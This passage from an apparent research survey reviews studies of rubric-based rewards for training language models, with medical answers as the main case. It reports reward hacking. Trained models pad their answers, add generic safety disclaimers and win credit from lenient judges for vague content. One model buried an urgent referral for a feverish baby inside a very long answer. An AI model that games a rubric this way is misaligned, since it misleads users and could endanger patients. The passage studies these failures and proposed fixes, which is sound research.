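GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. Using the rubric, these judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

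| Quality | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

After training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The model met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without knowing more about medicine.

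Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline, because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could go wrong. Their evidence is only correlational, since they didn't train a second model on balanced rubrics. They also ran each setup only once. When they tested the trained model on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, its overall rating fell by only 0.24. But the model had still been trained on imbalanced rubrics, so the smaller drop is little evidence of what training on balanced ones would do.

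The judges' instructions also made long answers more likely to lose. Even without the rubric, the judges had to score conciseness and relevance, and their instructions were to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. The scale for factual correctness used the number of errors instead of the error rate, so an answer three times as long would score lower even if its claims were just as reliable.

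When the model's answers to a given prompt met more presence criteria, they tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The rubric seems to have led the model to make more claims without making them more accurate. A reader who follows medical advice would still encounter more false statements.

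### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

Some of the credit was also undeserved. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the grader newly marked as met at each stage of training and measured what share all three stronger judges rejected. On medical prompts, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The rise was similar when they trained larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

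The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, treated implied points as stated, or accepted anything on the right topic.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, call the most extreme cases "Vacuous Credit". In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether that depends on the region. To earn the credit, the model has to ask where the patient lives. It only says that guidelines vary by region, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

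To see how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required, leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82.0% of the credits it had given to the full answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini awarded 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks instead, the two judges awarded 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the scores more, but most of the credit didn't depend on that content.

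For the bridge rubric, this would mean giving Answer A points for explaining the twisting because it says the deck "moved a great deal". A rubric can't reward specific writing if the judge gives vague writing the same points.

Fan and Yoon's remedy asks the judge for three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports that content. The criterion earns only the lowest of the three. They then apply two limits to the whole answer:

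$$\text{rubric reward} = \min(\text{rubric score},\ \text{support}) \times \frac{1+Q}{2}$$

Support measures how well evidence backs the answer's claims as a whole, and $Q$ is the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer with a rubric score of 0.8, support of 0.6 and a $Q$ of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Padding can therefore reduce an answer's reward by up to half, however many criteria it meets.

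The full method also rewrites unclear criteria during training and gives more weight to the kinds the model keeps missing. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on HealthBench's hard questions was 8.8% before training, 10.6% after ordinary rubric training and 13.0% with MetaRubric. Removing the evidence checks lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and freezing the criteria and weights lowered it by 3.2. Each result comes from one training run, so the 1.2-point difference could be chance. For comparison, Fan and Yoon also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm. It reached 13.3% on the same test, but MetaRubric scored highest in 19 of their 21 comparisons.

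### When easy points replace important ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that even a perfect judge wouldn't solve everything, because the usual reward adds up the points for each criterion. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as the right decision about calling an ambulance and is much easier to write, so a model can miss the decision and make up the points elsewhere.

Before any training, the researchers measured this incentive by editing a model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a paraphrase that kept the meaning.

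Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$. Suppose the bridge rubric groups the explanation of the twisting (8 points) with the deck's lack of stiffness (5 points). In a sum, mentioning stiffness always earns 5 points. In the group, an answer earns 13 points if it meets both criteria and none otherwise. Mentioning stiffness therefore adds 1.3 points on average if the model explains the twisting correctly 10% of the time, and 11.7 if it does so 90% of the time.

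ProRubric has a language model rewrite each group as a short paragraph, which the judge marks as met or not met. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. The clause works like the gates in some reward formulas, except that a failure removes one group's points instead of the entire reward.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times on each of several versions of the reward. They measured coverage with HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, and appropriateness with a separate set of physicians' criteria for judging whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient.

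| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for it, one of which was not to hide the referral in a long answer. The ProRubric model wrote 5,300 characters and met both criteria.

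Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding up points is itself harmful. A single rating for the whole list did about as well as ProRubric, so strict grouping isn't essential. None of these versions gives points for individual criteria.

It seems too early to rule out length as part of the problem with appropriateness. The researchers conclude that length isn't the cause, because halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter without making them more appropriate, but those answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's. A strong drift penalty kept answers to about 4,100 characters and appropriateness at 49.3, although the model also learned much less.

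ProRubric also remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The groups' points still add up, so writing more still pays. Whether the longer answers are worse overall depends on the judge and the subject. These are the shares of decided comparisons in which judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
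|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

In science, the two judges gave nearly opposite verdicts on the same answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek evidently favored the completeness despite the added length. The medical result is better supported because both judges and the physicians' criteria agree.

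### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Credits can also fail to separate two strong answers, which tie if both meet every criterion in a rubric, just as two error-free texts tie under deductions. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that mistakes in ranking the best answers do the most harm in training.

Their argument starts from the formula in which training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. Suppose the reward is an answer's rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, the top tenth of those answers makes up 63% of what the model writes, and the bottom half less than 1%. Scrambling the rewards within the bottom half therefore does almost no damage, but scrambling them within the top tenth ruins the result.

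The proof assumes that equally good answers always get equal scores, so it doesn't cover a common kind of error in which the longer of two equally good answers gets a higher score.

To improve how rubrics score the best answers, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from stronger models and scored them with the current rubric. They then gave the top two to GPT-4.1, which identified the differences between them and used these to add or refine criteria. Each repetition makes the rubric more demanding. Comparing the corrected Answer B with Answer C would reveal the missing explanation of why the designers overlooked the danger, which a rubric's author might never have thought of alone.

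They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each rubric and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The table shows how often the trained model won:

| How GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| After comparing two good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| After comparing two excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
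| After four varied pairs of excellent answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to judge the comparisons, because they wanted to test how well a rubric captures one judge's preferences. The win rates therefore don't show that people would agree with GPT-4.1's choices. The score on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also rose, from 30.0% to 35.1%. As with *Rubrics as Rewards*, the answers may have improved or may just have included more of the content the rubrics list.

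### Rewards for writing quality and originality

Rubrics for facts don't measure the quality of the prose. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on professional writers' edits of model-written paragraphs. The edits came from the study that sorted weak prose into seven faults. Each edited paragraph counts as better than its original, and the writers' 1-to-10 ratings show by how much. The reward models can therefore learn from what the writers added as well as what they cut.

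The best of these reward models picked the better text in 74% of pairs on a benchmark of 4,729 judgements. General-purpose models of the time scored close to chance and did especially badly when one text was by a person. One general-purpose model picked a model-written paragraph over a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature.

The team then had a model find weak passages in a draft and produce several revisions, which the reward model ranked. Nine experienced writers agreed with its preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point. This is useful evidence that the score tracks expert taste. However, the reward model only chose among finished revisions. Its mistakes would matter much more if a model were trained to maximize the score, and it gets about one pair in four wrong.

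Other researchers have built reinforcement learning rewards for stories. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025) rewards a model for connecting ideas, as scored by a language model. On a sample of stories, this reward correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of creativity. That is high compared with most automatic measures of originality, but it doesn't show that training improves the prose, because a model trained on a score can learn to raise it in ways that the sample didn't contain. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) proposes a reward model for storytelling that explains its judgement in words, on the grounds that a number alone doesn't show why one story is better.

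*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports more encouraging results for writing than for medicine. Training on summed criteria raised Qwen3-4B's score on WritingBench, a collection of varied writing tasks, from 49.2 to 64.6, and its score on a creative-writing test from 27.9 to 35.0. ProRubric reached 67.1 and 37.7. Answers also became more appropriate to the request. The researchers don't know why writing didn't show the decline they saw in medicine.

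These experiments don't show that the prose became less generic. Model judges measured the large gains, and the only professional readers judged revisions that a reward model had ranked, not text from a model trained on its score. A model could drop its old clichés and score well while developing new mannerisms. This is plausible because, according to research cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, AI text is recognizable by its vocabulary, formulaic structure and lack of originality, and neither paraphrasing nor "humanizing" it removes all of these signs. Similarly, agents revised the AI translations of fifteen novels to near-perfect scores on a list of literary questions, but readers still preferred the human versions.

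A convincing test would require people to read many outputs from the same trained model, because readers may find a mannerism fresh in one story and recognize it as a habit only after reading several more.

### What negative criteria still do

In a reward made only of credits, an extra sentence can gain points but never lose them. With negative criteria, that sentence can also lose points. How much these criteria help in practice depends on what they penalize and how the reward combines them with the credits.

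Gunjal and colleagues found no benefit from their pitfall criteria. Models trained with and without them both scored 37.2% on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that a language model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make. Some of the pitfall criteria also resemble presence criteria. One penalizes an answer that "does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast, and a model can avoid that penalty only by writing more. HealthBench was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit, because presence criteria hold 76% of its weight and a more concise answer would gain little.

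A penalty has more effect when the answer can't earn the points back. In the tests on edited medical answers, recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised the summed reward by 0.3 points, because no criterion forbade it. Grouping the same criteria turned this into a drop of 1.4 points, and ProRubric's failure clauses made the drop 5.8 points.

The clauses had less effect after training. Removing them lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5 and left coverage almost unchanged. Appropriateness fell in all three training runs, by 0.9 to 4.0 points, so the effect is probably real but small. The researchers removed only sentences with explicit failure wording, so the experiment may understate the effect.

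Adding one broad criterion to every rubric had a larger effect. The criterion required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary sum, it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the criteria had. With ProRubric, it raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. Coverage didn't fall in either case. So missing criteria and adding up the points both seem to partly explain the medical decline.

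The broad criterion has an unfair advantage in this test because it nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria that measure appropriateness. The training judge also applied it crudely. It marked the criterion as unmet for 54% of the original model's answers, and when a stronger judge reviewed a sample of those verdicts, it found about half unwarranted. The criterion discouraged padding, since adding rubric terms to the answers raised the failure rate to 82%. But it did little to protect the most important advice, because deleting the key sentence raised the rate only to 57%.
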